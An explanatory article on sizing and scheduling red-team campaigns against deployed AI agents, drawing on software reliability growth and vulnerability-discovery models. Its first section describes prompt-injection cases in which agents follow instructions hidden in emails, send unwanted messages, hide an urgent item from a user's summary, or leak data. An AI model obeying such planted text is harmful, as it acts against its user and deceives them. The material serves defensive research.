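# How often and how much to red-team deployed AI agents

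## What does red-teaming a deployed agent involve?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as email, a browser or a code runner, over several steps. Red-teaming an agent means deliberately attacking it, or arranging for outsiders to do so, to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Organisations that run agents must choose how much of this testing to do and how often to repeat it, but few studies have measured either for agents. Engineers have studied for decades when to stop testing ordinary software and whether finding its flaws leaves fewer for attackers to find. Their answers depend on assumptions about flaws that may not hold for agents.

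### The parts of an agent

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of AI models and conventional software. An assistant that handles an employee's email, for example, is built around a language model, which reads text and picks the next action. The developer gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types. Some of the assistant's tools fetch information (search the inbox, open an attachment) and others change things (send a message, delete a file). Permissions determine which accounts the tools can reach and what they can do there without approval. Memory keeps notes from one session to the next. The tools also bring in outside data, much of it written by strangers.

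Each part of an agent can help an attacker. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model that follows them well may also follow hostile ones. A system prompt can leak in conversation, which shows the attacker what rules to work around. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways to attack tools. Their code can contain ordinary bugs, and the model reads each tool's description as trusted text, so a malicious description can steer the agent. Memory can make an attack last. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes poisoned content that takes effect when the agent recalls it in a later session. Permissions mostly affect how much damage an attack can do. An agent that can send money will send it with the user's authority, even when it is following an attacker's instruction. Outside data is usually the easiest part to exploit,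 because anyone can send an email.

A plain chatbot has essentially one route of attack, from the user's text to the model's reply. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between flexibility and security, in which each tool, memory store or data source added to an agent opens more routes. Two products built on the same model can therefore fail in quite different ways, and testing one combination of parts may reveal little about another.

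### A hostile email

Most research on attacks against agents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make an agent act against its user by hiding instructions in content the agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a harmless demonstration against the company's own browser agent.

The attacker first sends the user an email containing an instruction to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent opens the hostile email, and its text enters the model's input along with the user's request. Language models often fail to separate instructions from material they are only supposed to read. The agent follows the planted instruction, sends the resignation, and never writes the out-of-office reply.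 The attacker needs no password and no access to the user's computer.

Some attacks include an instruction to hide the result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario set for competitors in which a fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the inbox summary. The user then sees a summary that is missing the one urgent item. Testers therefore have to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool, which passes a red-team test designed for a chatbot but fails one designed for an agent.

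Criminals have started to try hiding prompt injections in emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at human readers and AI assistants at once.

### Who does the attacking

The fullest account of expert testing comes from Microsoft, whose red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the harm an attacker might want to cause and working backwards to the ways to cause it. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to identify a product's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the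 script to extract private user data. Another operation found an outdated video-processing component with a well-known type of flaw, which the product team fixed by updating and isolating the component.

Experts produce a modest number of findings and explain them. The findings often include chains of steps that no test of the model alone would reveal. Expert testing is also slow, and Microsoft's team found fully manual testing impractical as the number of products grew, so it built software to automate parts of the work. The team's account is good evidence of what testers find, but it has no comparison group of untested products, so it is only weak evidence of how much harm testing prevents.

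Public competitions involve many attackers but test in less depth. Dziemian and colleagues drew 464 participants to a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, which the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers. Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios and broke every model at least once. The contest produced a large, varied set of attacks and success rates that can be compared between models. Participants saw the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers would have this information, so the success rates are not forecasts of real incidents. Gray Swan has since made the contest recurring, with rounds in June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

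A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid report rather than for their time, and they usually test the live product. The organisation sets the rules for what counts as valid. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems in March, it required that a prompt injection against its agents work at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but also attacks that work one time in twenty, which would still be useful to a criminal with a list of ten thousand addresses.

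Automated attackers are models that developers train or instruct to break other models. The one that found the resignation attack drafts an injection, sends it to a simulator of the target agent, studies the simulated reasoning and actions, and revises the draft. It repeats this several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successor. On a replica of the competition scenarios, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers. It also got a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Automated attackers can produce enough attacks for developers to train more resistant models. But the kinds of attack they cover depend on their own training, and the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), lists multi-turn and image-based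 attacks among the areas where the system has had less practice.

The cheapest form of testing is to rerun a regression suite, a stored set of past successful attacks, after every change to the system. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an open-source tool from a software-security foundation, exists because a small change to a prompt, a model setting or a tool's permissions can bring back an old failure without anyone noticing. The suite reports passes and failures only on known attacks, so it becomes less useful as new techniques appear. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* advises security teams to keep adding new techniques to the library rather than rerun the same set indefinitely.

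Large organisations use several of these together. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a single catalogue of findings from human testers, automated testers, a bounty programme and published attacks. Google's staff reproduce each finding, check whether it is already in the catalogue, and assign it to a technique. Checking for duplicates is not straightforward, because two findings can be the same in more than one sense.

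### What testers count

An *attempt* is one try at making the agent do a specified forbidden thing. A *successful attack* is one input that worked. A *technique* is the way an attack overrides the agent's instructions, as distinct from the attack's wording. A *weakness* is an underlying flaw that a single fix could remove.

Suppose that testers make 1,000 attempts to get the email assistant to forward an invoice to a stranger, and 20 succeed. The attack success rate, successful attacks divided by attempts, is 2 per cent. On reading the 20 emails, the testers sort them like this:

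| Technique | Successful attacks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text laid out to look like a new message from the user | 14 | The email tool passes formatting marks through to the model |
| Text laid out to look like the model's own reasoning | 4 | The email tool passes formatting marks through to the model |
| A request to remember a forwarding rule for later | 2 | The assistant writes to memory without asking the user |

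So there are 20 successful attacks, three techniques and two weaknesses. The numbers are invented, but competitors used the first two techniques against the models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest.

The choice of unit affects how effective a repair appears. If the developer strips the formatting marks, 18 of the 20 attacks stop working and the success rate on the same 1,000 attempts drops to 0.2 per cent, but one of the two weaknesses remains. If the developer instead installs a filter that blocks the exact wording of all 20 emails, the success rate on those attempts drops to zero, but both weaknesses remain and anyone can exploit them by rewording the emails.

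Ordinary software has a similar convention. NIST, the US standards institute, sets out counting rules for the public list of known vulnerabilities, under which an assessor asks whether someone could fix a bug independently of others. Weaknesses in agents are rarely this easy to separate. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for attacks that exploit several weaknesses at once and for weaknesses that need more than one remedy, and estimating how many weaknesses a set of successful attacks exploits is itself a research problem.

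Even attempts have to be counted carefully, because competitors in the contest could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and only then decide whether to submit it for judging. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks. The success rate was 3.2 per cent over attempts, the measure they use, and 12.8 per cent over submissions. Many winning attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same models.

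### The decision

Testing is worth its cost when it finds weaknesses that an attacker would otherwise have used, and when the repairs last. Suppose a campaign, one bounded round of red-teaming, finds ten weaknesses and the developer repairs them all. If attackers would have found only one of the ten before a redesign removed them all, the organisation has paid for ten findings but benefited from only one. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no amount of work makes a system unbreakable, so the defender should aim to make a successful attack cost much more than the attacker would gain from it.

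How much a red-teaming campaign achieves depends on depletion, rediscovery and renewal. *Depletion* is the fall in the number of weaknesses left to find as testers find them and developers repair them. When depletion is fast, testers find fewer weaknesses with each further week of work, and attackers also have fewer to find. *Rediscovery* happens when a second party independently finds a known weakness. If attackers seldom find the same weaknesses as testers, most repairs fix weaknesses that attackers would not have used. *Renewal* is the arrival of new weaknesses through model updates, new tools, changed prompts or new attack techniques. It can happen even when nobody has changed the agent, because a new technique may work on a system that resisted all the old ones.

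"How much" refers to the effort in one campaign and depends mainly on depletion and rediscovery, while "how often" refers to the timing of campaigns and depends mainly on renewal. An organisation has to decide them together because both draw on the same budget. With twelve tester-weeks a year, it could run a single twelve-week campaign, which has time to reach the weaknesses that take long to find but leaves the agent untested through forty weeks of updates. Or it could run four three-week campaigns, which would catch most changes within a few months but spend part of each campaign relearning the system. The four short campaigns are better if three weeks of work exhausts most of what testers can find, and the single long one is better if the agent hardly changes and its weaknesses are hard to reach.

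## How do reliability engineers decide when to stop testing?

To choose between one long campaign and several short ones, a team has to estimate how fast testers will run out of things to find. Software engineers have made such estimates since the early 1970s. They plot the total number of faults found against testing effort, which gives a discovery curve, and fit a formula to it. The formula is called a software reliability growth model because a program becomes more reliable as developers repair what testers find. Engineers use the fitted curve to estimate how many faults remain and how long the next one will take to find. In this literature, a fault is a mistake in the program, and a failure is what happens when the running program hits it.

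### Three models of the discovery curve

Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*, proposed one of the first of these models. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, set out its assumptions. A program starts with a fixed number of faults, N. All of them are equally easy to find, and each adds the same amount, φ, to the rate at which the program fails. When a failure occurs, developers repair the fault behind it at once and without error. Before the i-th failure they have already removed i − 1 faults, so:

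failure rate before the i-th failure = φ(N − i + 1)

Suppose a program starts with 100 faults (N) and each causes failures at a rate of 0.02 per hour (φ). The program at first fails twice an hour, so testers wait half an hour on average to find the first fault. After they repair 90 faults, the program fails 0.2 times an hour and the average wait for the next fault is five hours. The last fault takes 50 hours to find on average.

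Goel and Okumoto (1979) kept the same picture of faults running out but treated the total as uncertain. As *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) explains, N is a fixed number in the older model and only an expected number in theirs. The count of faults found in any stretch of testing follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. Write m(t) for the expected number of faults found after t hours, a for the expected total, and b for the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. New findings arrive in proportion to what is left:

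dm/dt = b(a − m)

Since testers have found nothing at the start, m(0) = 0, and the solution is:

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

The term exp(−bt) is the fraction of faults still unfound after t hours. With b at 0.02 per hour, that fraction halves every 35 hours.

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, gave up the finite total. In their model:

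m(t) = α ln(βt + 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, α scales the total number of faults found, and β sets how soon the rate of finding them begins to slow. Testers start by finding αβ faults an hour, and after t hours they find αβ/(βt + 1) an hour. The rate keeps falling, but the total never levels off. Late in testing, each doubling of the hours brings roughly as many new faults as the last.

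No program has infinitely many faults, but Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, a report on four software releases at the computer maker Tandem, accepts the assumption of infinite faults as practical because developers rewrite the code before anyone has found all its faults.

The two curves can be very hard to tell apart during testing. In the invented example below, both start at two faults an hour. The first has a = 100 and b = 0.02, and the second has α = 60 and β = 1/30.

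| Hours of testing | Faults found, Goel-Okumoto | Faults found, Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39 | 36 |
| 50 | 63 | 59 |
| 100 | 86 | 88 |
| 200 | 98 | 122 |
| 400 | 100 | 160 |

For the first 100 hours, the gap is never more than about five faults, which is less than the random variation expected in counts of this size. At that point, a team cannot tell from its data whether it has 14 faults left to find or an unlimited number.

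### Fitting a model to the findings

There are two common ways to choose the parameters. Least squares picks the values that make the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the observed totals as small as possible. Maximum likelihood picks the values under which the observed counts would have been most probable. For the Goel-Okumoto model, if testers have found f faults in T hours, maximum likelihood gives:

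a = f / (1 − exp(−bT))

This makes the curve pass through the latest total. A computer then finds b by trial and error from how quickly the weekly counts fell. Wood used weekly counts and got the best single estimates from a form of least squares, but preferred maximum likelihood for stating their uncertainty.

When there are just two equal periods of testing, engineers can do the calculation by hand. Suppose testers find 63 faults in the first 50 hours and 23 in the next 50. The second count is 36.5 per cent of the first, so exp(−50b) = 0.365 and b is about 0.020. The formula then gives a total of about 99 faults, about 13 of which remain unfound.

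The estimate of remaining faults is sensitive to chance, though. The count of 23 faults in the second period could easily have been five higher or lower. With 28 faults, the estimate rises to 22, and with 18 it falls to 7.

The problem is much worse early in testing. If a team has tested for only 50 hours and found 39 faults in the first half and 24 in the second, its estimated total is 101. Five more faults in the second half would have raised the estimate to 152, and if the second half had produced as many faults as the first, there would be no finite estimate. Littlewood and Sofer describe the same problem in the Jelinski-Moranda model. In one of the real failure records they examined, the estimated number of faults stayed infinite for the first 150 failures.

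For this reason, *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) warns that the models may give unreasonable results when the data show no slowdown. When analysts do see a slowdown, they usually fit several models and compare them on measures such as the share of variation in the data that each explains. But these measures only show how well a curve fits existing findings, and two curves that fit about equally well can predict different future findings.

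### When another hour stops paying

Okumoto and Goel (1980) turned the second of these models into a decision rule by adding costs. A fault usually costs more to deal with after release than before. Let s be the difference, which is the saving from each fault found before release, and let c be the cost of an hour of testing. The expected net benefit of testing for T hours is:

s·a(1 − exp(−bT)) − cT

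The savings grow more and more slowly while the cost grows steadily, so the benefit peaks at the moment when the next hour saves exactly what it costs. At time T, testers are finding ab·exp(−bT) faults an hour. Setting the value of those faults equal to the cost of the hour gives the stopping time:

s·a·b·exp(−bT) = c, so T = (1/b) ln(sab/c)

If sab is smaller than c, even the first hour costs more than it saves, and the team should not test at all.

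Suppose a program has 100 expected faults, a detection rate b of 0.02 per hour, a saving of 50 per fault and a testing cost of 10 per hour. The first hour finds about two faults and saves about 100. The stopping time is 50 × ln(10), or about 115 hours. By then testers have found 90 faults, saving 4,500 for about 1,150 of testing, and about 10 faults remain. Another 115 hours would cost another 1,150 and find nine more faults, saving only 450.

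The number of faults left at the stopping time is c/(sb), which does not depend on the starting total, a. A program that begins with 200 faults needs 150 hours of testing instead of 115, but its team also stops with ten left. A larger saving per fault reduces the number left. If each fault found before release saves 500 instead of 50, the team in the 115-hour example should test for 230 hours and leave one.

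The stopping time depends a good deal on the choice of model. On the Musa-Okumoto curve in the table, with the same costs, the right time to stop is 270 hours. But the break-even rate is c/s, or one fault every five hours, on both curves. A team that doesn't know which curve it is on can therefore ignore the predicted stopping time and watch how often it finds faults. That rate takes a while to estimate, because 20 hours of testing at the break-even rate produce only about four faults, and chance could easily make that two or six.

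For red-teaming, s, the saving, is the hard number to estimate. Nearly every customer of a word processor will run into a fault in its print command, but a weakness in an agent does no damage until an attacker finds it and uses it. The saving is therefore the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that someone would have carried it out before the weakness disappeared for other reasons. Few organisations know that chance even roughly. If it is one in ten rather than certain, the saving in the example drops from 50 to 5, sab equals c, and under the rule the right amount of testing is zero.

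### What the models take for granted

The Goel-Okumoto curve and the stopping rule depend on five main assumptions. Wood compared similar assumptions with what happened at Tandem, and most of them were wrong to some degree.

| Assumption | What it requires | Wood's experience at Tandem |
|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Nobody adds code during testing | Developers added repairs and new features throughout |
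| Testing resembles use | Testers meet faults in the same proportions as customers do | Customers ran too many configurations for testers to copy |
| Equal detectability | Every fault is equally easy to find | Hours spent on poorly tested code usually found more faults |
| Perfect repair | Each repair removes a fault and adds none | Repairs introduced new faults, and retests were narrower than the original tests |
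| Independent failures | One finding does not make another more likely | Reasonable, except in sections that developers had tested badly |

Modellers have tried to relax several of these assumptions. For instance, Jelinski and Moranda (1980) reported two further models in *Metrics of Software Quality* for programs that grow during debugging. Wood thought that small violations are probably indistinguishable from noise and that large ones force the analyst to revise the model.

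The models also assume that every unit of effort on the horizontal axis is equal. At Tandem, neither days nor tests met this assumption. One set ran 100 tests in an hour, while some single tests took 24 hours and put far more strain on the software. Wood got credible results only by measuring effort in hours of computer running time. Agent red-teaming has no obvious equivalent. An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts in the time a human expert takes to read the tool descriptions, so a curve that combines their results and measures effort in attempts could bend sharply just because the expert stopped testing for a while.

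The assumption about use is the most problematic one for security. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a forecast from test data holds only if the tests are statistically representative of real use. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Attackers, unlike ordinary users, look for faults and try something else when one method is blocked, so last month's attacks may be a poor sample of next month's. A red team can find everything its own methods will uncover and still learn little about an attacker who uses different ones.

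The independence assumption is also doubtful for agents. In the invoice example in the previous section, 18 of the 20 successful attacks exploited a single weakness in the email tool. Once a tester discovers that formatting marks get through, more successes follow quickly. A plot of successful attacks would then rise steeply, even though the tester had found only one new weakness.

### How well the forecasts have done

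Wood's results are among the most encouraging. After testing, the models predicted 33 remaining faults in Tandem's first release, 33 in the second and third combined, and 10 in the fourth. In the first year of use, customers and staff found 34, 28 and 9. The simple Goel-Okumoto model was also more stable and accurate than the others he tried, including the logarithmic one.

These figures look better than they are, as Wood acknowledges. He had to modify the data or the technique for each release, including using a special two-stage model for the second and third, and found no single method that worked for all of them. An organisation making a forecast before release would not know which adjustment would prove right. The estimates also took a long time to settle. Seven weeks into testing the third release, the model's estimate of the total number of faults was 5,000 when Wood measured effort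 in hours, and 400 when he measured it as a percentage of the planned hours. The correct total was about 100. Changing the units should not change the total, so there was not yet enough data to estimate it reliably.

Littlewood and Sofer tested the Jelinski-Moranda model on failure records that John Musa had collected from real projects, and its predictions were too optimistic in almost every case. For one system, from the 25th failure onwards, the estimated total number of faults kept matching the number already found, which implied that none remained, yet the program kept failing. The same thing happened in another system from the 76th failure to the 99th. Littlewood and Sofer partly blamed the fitting method. Their revised version, which starts from a range of possible values for the failure rate, predicted better on every record they compared. They also suspected the assumption that every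 repair brings the same improvement.

The direction of this error matters for a stopping rule because a team that believes it has found the last fault will stop testing, and it will be most confident in that decision when the model has failed.

More recent work has not removed the difficulty. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, refitted a failure history from IBM using 14 days of data. The fitted curve bends upwards over that period, as if testers were finding faults faster and faster. The same curve, extended to 21 days, starts to flatten at about day 14.6. This turning point comes from the formula, since the fit used no data from after day 14. Huynh also tried to infer the true shape of the curve from simulated histories where the right answer was known. In one group of 200 histories, the procedure gave a definite count of turning points for 22,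 and 11 of those counts were wrong.

No model is reliable in all circumstances, and nobody can pick the best one in advance. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a team run several on its own data, check each model's earlier predictions against the failures that followed, and gradually learn which to trust. They thought this often gave accurate forecasts when the reliability target was modest. The method needs a long run of failures from one product under fairly steady conditions.

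### When testing finds nothing

A red team may also finish a campaign with no successful attacks, and its employer will want to know how much that says about the agent's safety. Littlewood and Strigini reached a discouraging answer to this question for ordinary software.

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate. They treat the rate as constant but unknown, and use Bayes' theorem to update the observer's beliefs after the quiet period. The chance that the program will run for a further t hours without failing is then:

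t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify only 50 per cent confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failure. The record makes high failure rates implausible, but a system that fails around once per thousand hours would often produce the same record. To be 99 per cent sure of the next thousand hours, the observer would need to have seen 99,000 hours without failure.

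Littlewood and Strigini were considering aircraft, for which regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By this reasoning, a program needs a billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 100,000 years on one machine, to have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure. Less testing is enough only if the observer starts with strong beliefs about the program. In their example, someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand must more or less believe the program is that reliable before testing starts.

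The same formula, with attempts in place of hours, gives a rough estimate of how likely an agent is to resist later attacks after a clean red-team result. Suppose an email assistant resists 1,000 attempts, and criminals then make 10,000 of the same kind. The chance that it resists them all is 1,000/11,000, or 9 per cent. This figure comes from a model, and nobody has measured it on agents. It is also optimistic because it assumes that the criminals are no better than the testers.

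Testing that does find faults also has diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and about 6,400 units of running time. It had risen to 1,054 units after 130 failures and about 74,400 units of running time, so nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the estimate less than fourfold. They attribute this to some faults causing failures more often than others, since those faults tend to be found first. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

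Cheaper computing has since made very long tests practical, and automated attackers may do the same for red-teaming. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the argument after two decades and thought its main point still held. When tests run by the million on simulators, they wrote, the doubts become whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each test as passed or failed can be trusted. Both doubts apply to agents, because the target is often a replica and the judge is often another language model. How much a test can establish depends on the system and on what else people know about it, and Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that their earlier paper had set one numerical limit for all software.

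### Applying the models to agents

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) surveys how far the older methods apply to AI. It argues that engineers can keep these models if they redefine the terms. A team would first decide what counts as a failure, such as an unsafe tool call, the use of out-of-date memory or a departure from a sandbox (a closed-off test environment). It would record each failure and the agent's exposure, which is the amount of work in which a failure could have happened, measured in task hours or tool calls. It would also log which versions of the model, documents, memory and permission rules were in use. Retraining the model or tightening a permission would count as a repair, and the team would compare the failure rate before and after.

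Pan and colleagues' worked example comes from self-driving cars. Between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies testing on California's roads reported that cars had left self-driving mode 479 times. Pan and colleagues divided the monthly counts by the miles driven. The rate fell by about 7 per cent a month at Cruise and 14 per cent at Pony AI. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by 2 per cent, but this was too small to distinguish from no change once they allowed for how unevenly the events were spread over the months. Zoox showed no improvement. The companies would have ranked differently without the adjustment for mileage. The analysis measures a trend and doesn't estimate how many faults are left, so a company could use it to judge whether its testing programme is working but not when to end it.

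The survey's closest case to red-teaming is a 2025 study by Faddi and colleagues, who attacked an image classifier with small, deliberate changes to its input images. They retrained it as they went and fitted growth models to the number of misclassified images. The models fit the data better when they included the strength and mix of the attacks. However, the classifier had no tools or memory, and a misclassified image is closer to a successful attack than to a weakness.

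Pan and colleagues report no model fitted to AI agents' red-team results or failures in use. They say the same toolkit can be applied "once the corresponding field records are collected", but the public data repository they draw on has none for agents built on language models. They consider this shortage of records a bigger obstacle than any gap in the statistical methods.

Red teams can supply such records more easily than most, because they can log every attempt, including the failures. The Gray Swan contest's count of attempts measures exposure far better than anything in most incident reports. But a growth model also requires the number of separate weaknesses behind the contest's 8,648 successful attacks, and when in testing each one was first found. Someone would therefore have to decide which attacks were duplicates. Repairs could wait until the end of the campaign, since Wood notes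 that leaving out duplicate findings partly makes up for faults that developers have not yet fixed.

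## Does finding flaws in ordinary software leave attackers fewer to find?

Engineers built reliability growth models for faults that cause trouble in normal use. A vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit, usually causes no trouble until someone looks for it. The number found each month therefore depends on how many people are looking as well as how many vulnerabilities are left. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to separate these two effects, partly to settle whether hunting for vulnerabilities makes software safer.

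### Adding a searcher to the model

In 2005 Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya, computer scientists at Colorado State University, proposed what became the best-known vulnerability discovery model. They reasoned that few people study a new product. As it gains users, more researchers and attackers take an interest and findings speed up, until the remaining vulnerabilities become scarce. If y is the number found so far and B is the total, the rate of discovery is:

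dy/dt = Ay(B − y)

The factor B − y also appears in the Goel-Okumoto model. The factor y is new. It uses the number already found as a stand-in for the attention the product attracts, and the constant A sets the overall speed. The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic:

y(t) = B / (BC·exp(−ABt) + 1)

C depends on how many vulnerabilities people knew about at the start. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities, two of them known at release, and A is 0.001 per month. Rounded to whole numbers, the model gives:

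| Year | Found during the year | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 94 |
| 2 | 12 | 82 |
| 3 | 24 | 57 |
| 4 | 29 | 29 |
| 5 | 18 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 |

In this example, the number of flaws found each year rises for four years, even though the developers fix every one and add no new ones. Someone who saw only the counts would think the program was getting worse.

Past findings are a crude measure of attention, and the S-shape doesn't suit every stage of a product's life. When Fabio Massacci and Viet Hung Nguyen later tested most of the existing discovery models on web browsers, a straight line did best for the first six to twelve months after a release, and S-shaped logistic models did better after that. Estimating the total number of vulnerabilities requires a bend in the curve, which a straight line lacks. So in a product's first year, it may be almost impossible to tell from past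 findings how many vulnerabilities remain.

### Rescorla's case against looking

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) made the sharpest challenge to vulnerability hunting. He used data from ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by NIST. After selecting widely affected programs and dating each vulnerability by the oldest release that contained it, he had 1,391 vulnerabilities left. If hunting depletes the stock of vulnerabilities, people should find fewer of them in a given release as it gets older.

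Rescorla first examined the vulnerabilities found in four operating systems: 111 in Windows NT 4.0, 106 in Solaris 2.5.1, 51 in Red Hat Linux 7.0 and 39 in FreeBSD 4.0. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the quarterly counts and found no significant decline for any of the four systems. The NT counts were so irregular that the exponential fit failed. He then grouped the vulnerabilities by the year they first shipped, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

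The discovery rate for all 1,391 vulnerabilities together did decline, but Rescorla distrusted this result because programs released late in his study period could not yet have had any old vulnerabilities, so the pooled data exaggerated the decline. Even this exaggerated decline was slow. Its time constant of 48.6 months implies that half the vulnerabilities would still be undiscovered after 2.8 years.

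He also argued that repairs can do harm. In the early 2000s, fixing a product usually meant publishing a patch, which told attackers where the flaw was while many users had yet to install it. Let p be the chance that attackers would have found the vulnerability by themselves. Let C_pub be the damage they do after the announcement, and C_priv the damage they would have done in secret beforehand. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if:

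p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret phase would cause half as much damage as the public one, p has to exceed two thirds. If the stock of vulnerabilities is so large that hunting barely reduces it, p is close to zero for any one of them. Rescorla added that delay has some value even if attackers eventually find everything, because people prefer a future loss to a present one. He calculated that, with future losses discounted at 3 per cent a year, disclosure by a researcher is worthwhile only if discovery by attackers would be at least about 12 per cent more damaging.

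This second argument is weaker for a company that runs its own agent, because the company can often repair the system for all users at once without announcing anything. Rescorla accepted that the calculation changes when developers can fix a flaw without revealing it. But the first argument would still apply. If the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, each repair removes one that attackers were unlikely to find anyway.

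### OpenBSD's old code

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested Rescorla's result on better data. People who reported a vulnerability often checked only recent versions of a program, so an old flaw could look new in ICAT. Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and keep a public record of every change to its code. They used that record to trace each vulnerability back to the release that introduced it.

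The study found 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 were already in the code at the start. It counted only those 87, so that flaws in newly added code would not hide any fall in the number of old ones left to find. Reports of old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. A separate trend test also found a significant decline, though only by the end of the sixth year.

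The two sides disagree more about what to conclude from the numbers than about the numbers themselves. A fall from 58 to 28 over three and three-quarter years is a halving about every three and a half years. That is about as slow as the slowest depletion Rescorla was willing to consider, and it would sometimes not have shown up in his data. His record for FreeBSD 4.0 covers only about three years. At that rate of decline, its 39 vulnerabilities would have split into about 22 in the first half and 17 in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

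The Windows NT 4.0 record is harder to reconcile with depletion because it covers almost seven years. The same speed of depletion would have produced about 73 findings in the first half and 38 in the second, but Rescorla saw no such drop. However, he thought the overall level of bug-hunting was fairly stable from 1999, and NT 4.0 had come out in 1996. If more people were looking for bugs each year before 1999, their added findings could have hidden a decline in the number of flaws left, as in the logistic model.

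A change in effort could also have misled Ozment and Schechter, in the opposite direction. They had no record of how many people searched OpenBSD or for how long. If people had lost interest in the old code, reports would have fallen even if the flaws were not running out. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. That could mean that more people find more vulnerabilities or that more vulnerabilities keep more people busy, but in either case the number of fixes partly reflects how many people were working on them.

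OpenBSD also shows that a model can fit the data well and still forecast badly. In an earlier analysis, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment fitted ten models to 39 vulnerabilities found over 30 months. The two that fitted acceptably put the total at about 43 and 50. The study with Schechter began five and a half months later, drew on more databases and ran for much longer. It counted 87 vulnerabilities in nearly the same code. The forecasts were too optimistic, like those of the Jelinski-Moranda model on Musa's failure records.

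That later study gives its own estimate, that hunters had found 67.6 per cent of the old vulnerabilities by 2005. The figure comes from Musa's logarithmic model, the only one of seven that passed tests of both fit and prediction. The model's curve never levels off, so it is not obvious what total the 67.6 per cent refers to. The drop in the rate of findings, from about one every 20 days to one every 42, is a more reliable result.

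Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. The number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code fell over successive releases of both products. New code was not reliably safer than old code, so they attributed the improvement to fixing flaws inherited from earlier releases. But they could count only vulnerabilities found by 2020. A tenth of OpenBSD's had taken more than seven years to find and fix, so the counts for the most recent releases were bound to be too low.

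Some flaws also disappear without anyone finding them. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (Lohn, 2018) compared 47 versions of Firefox line by line. Developers had changed about half of the distinct lines of C++ code over 43 versions. In the browser's JavaScript files, the fitted curve suggested that they would never change about two thirds of the lines. A routine rewrite may remove a vulnerability from frequently changed code before any attacker notices it, so finding it early gains little, but a vulnerability in code that developers rarely change can last for decades.

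On balance, finding flaws in old, stable code seems to leave fewer for attackers to find, but over years rather than months. The best evidence comes from a single project with unusually careful developers, and even there nobody measured how much effort went into finding flaws.

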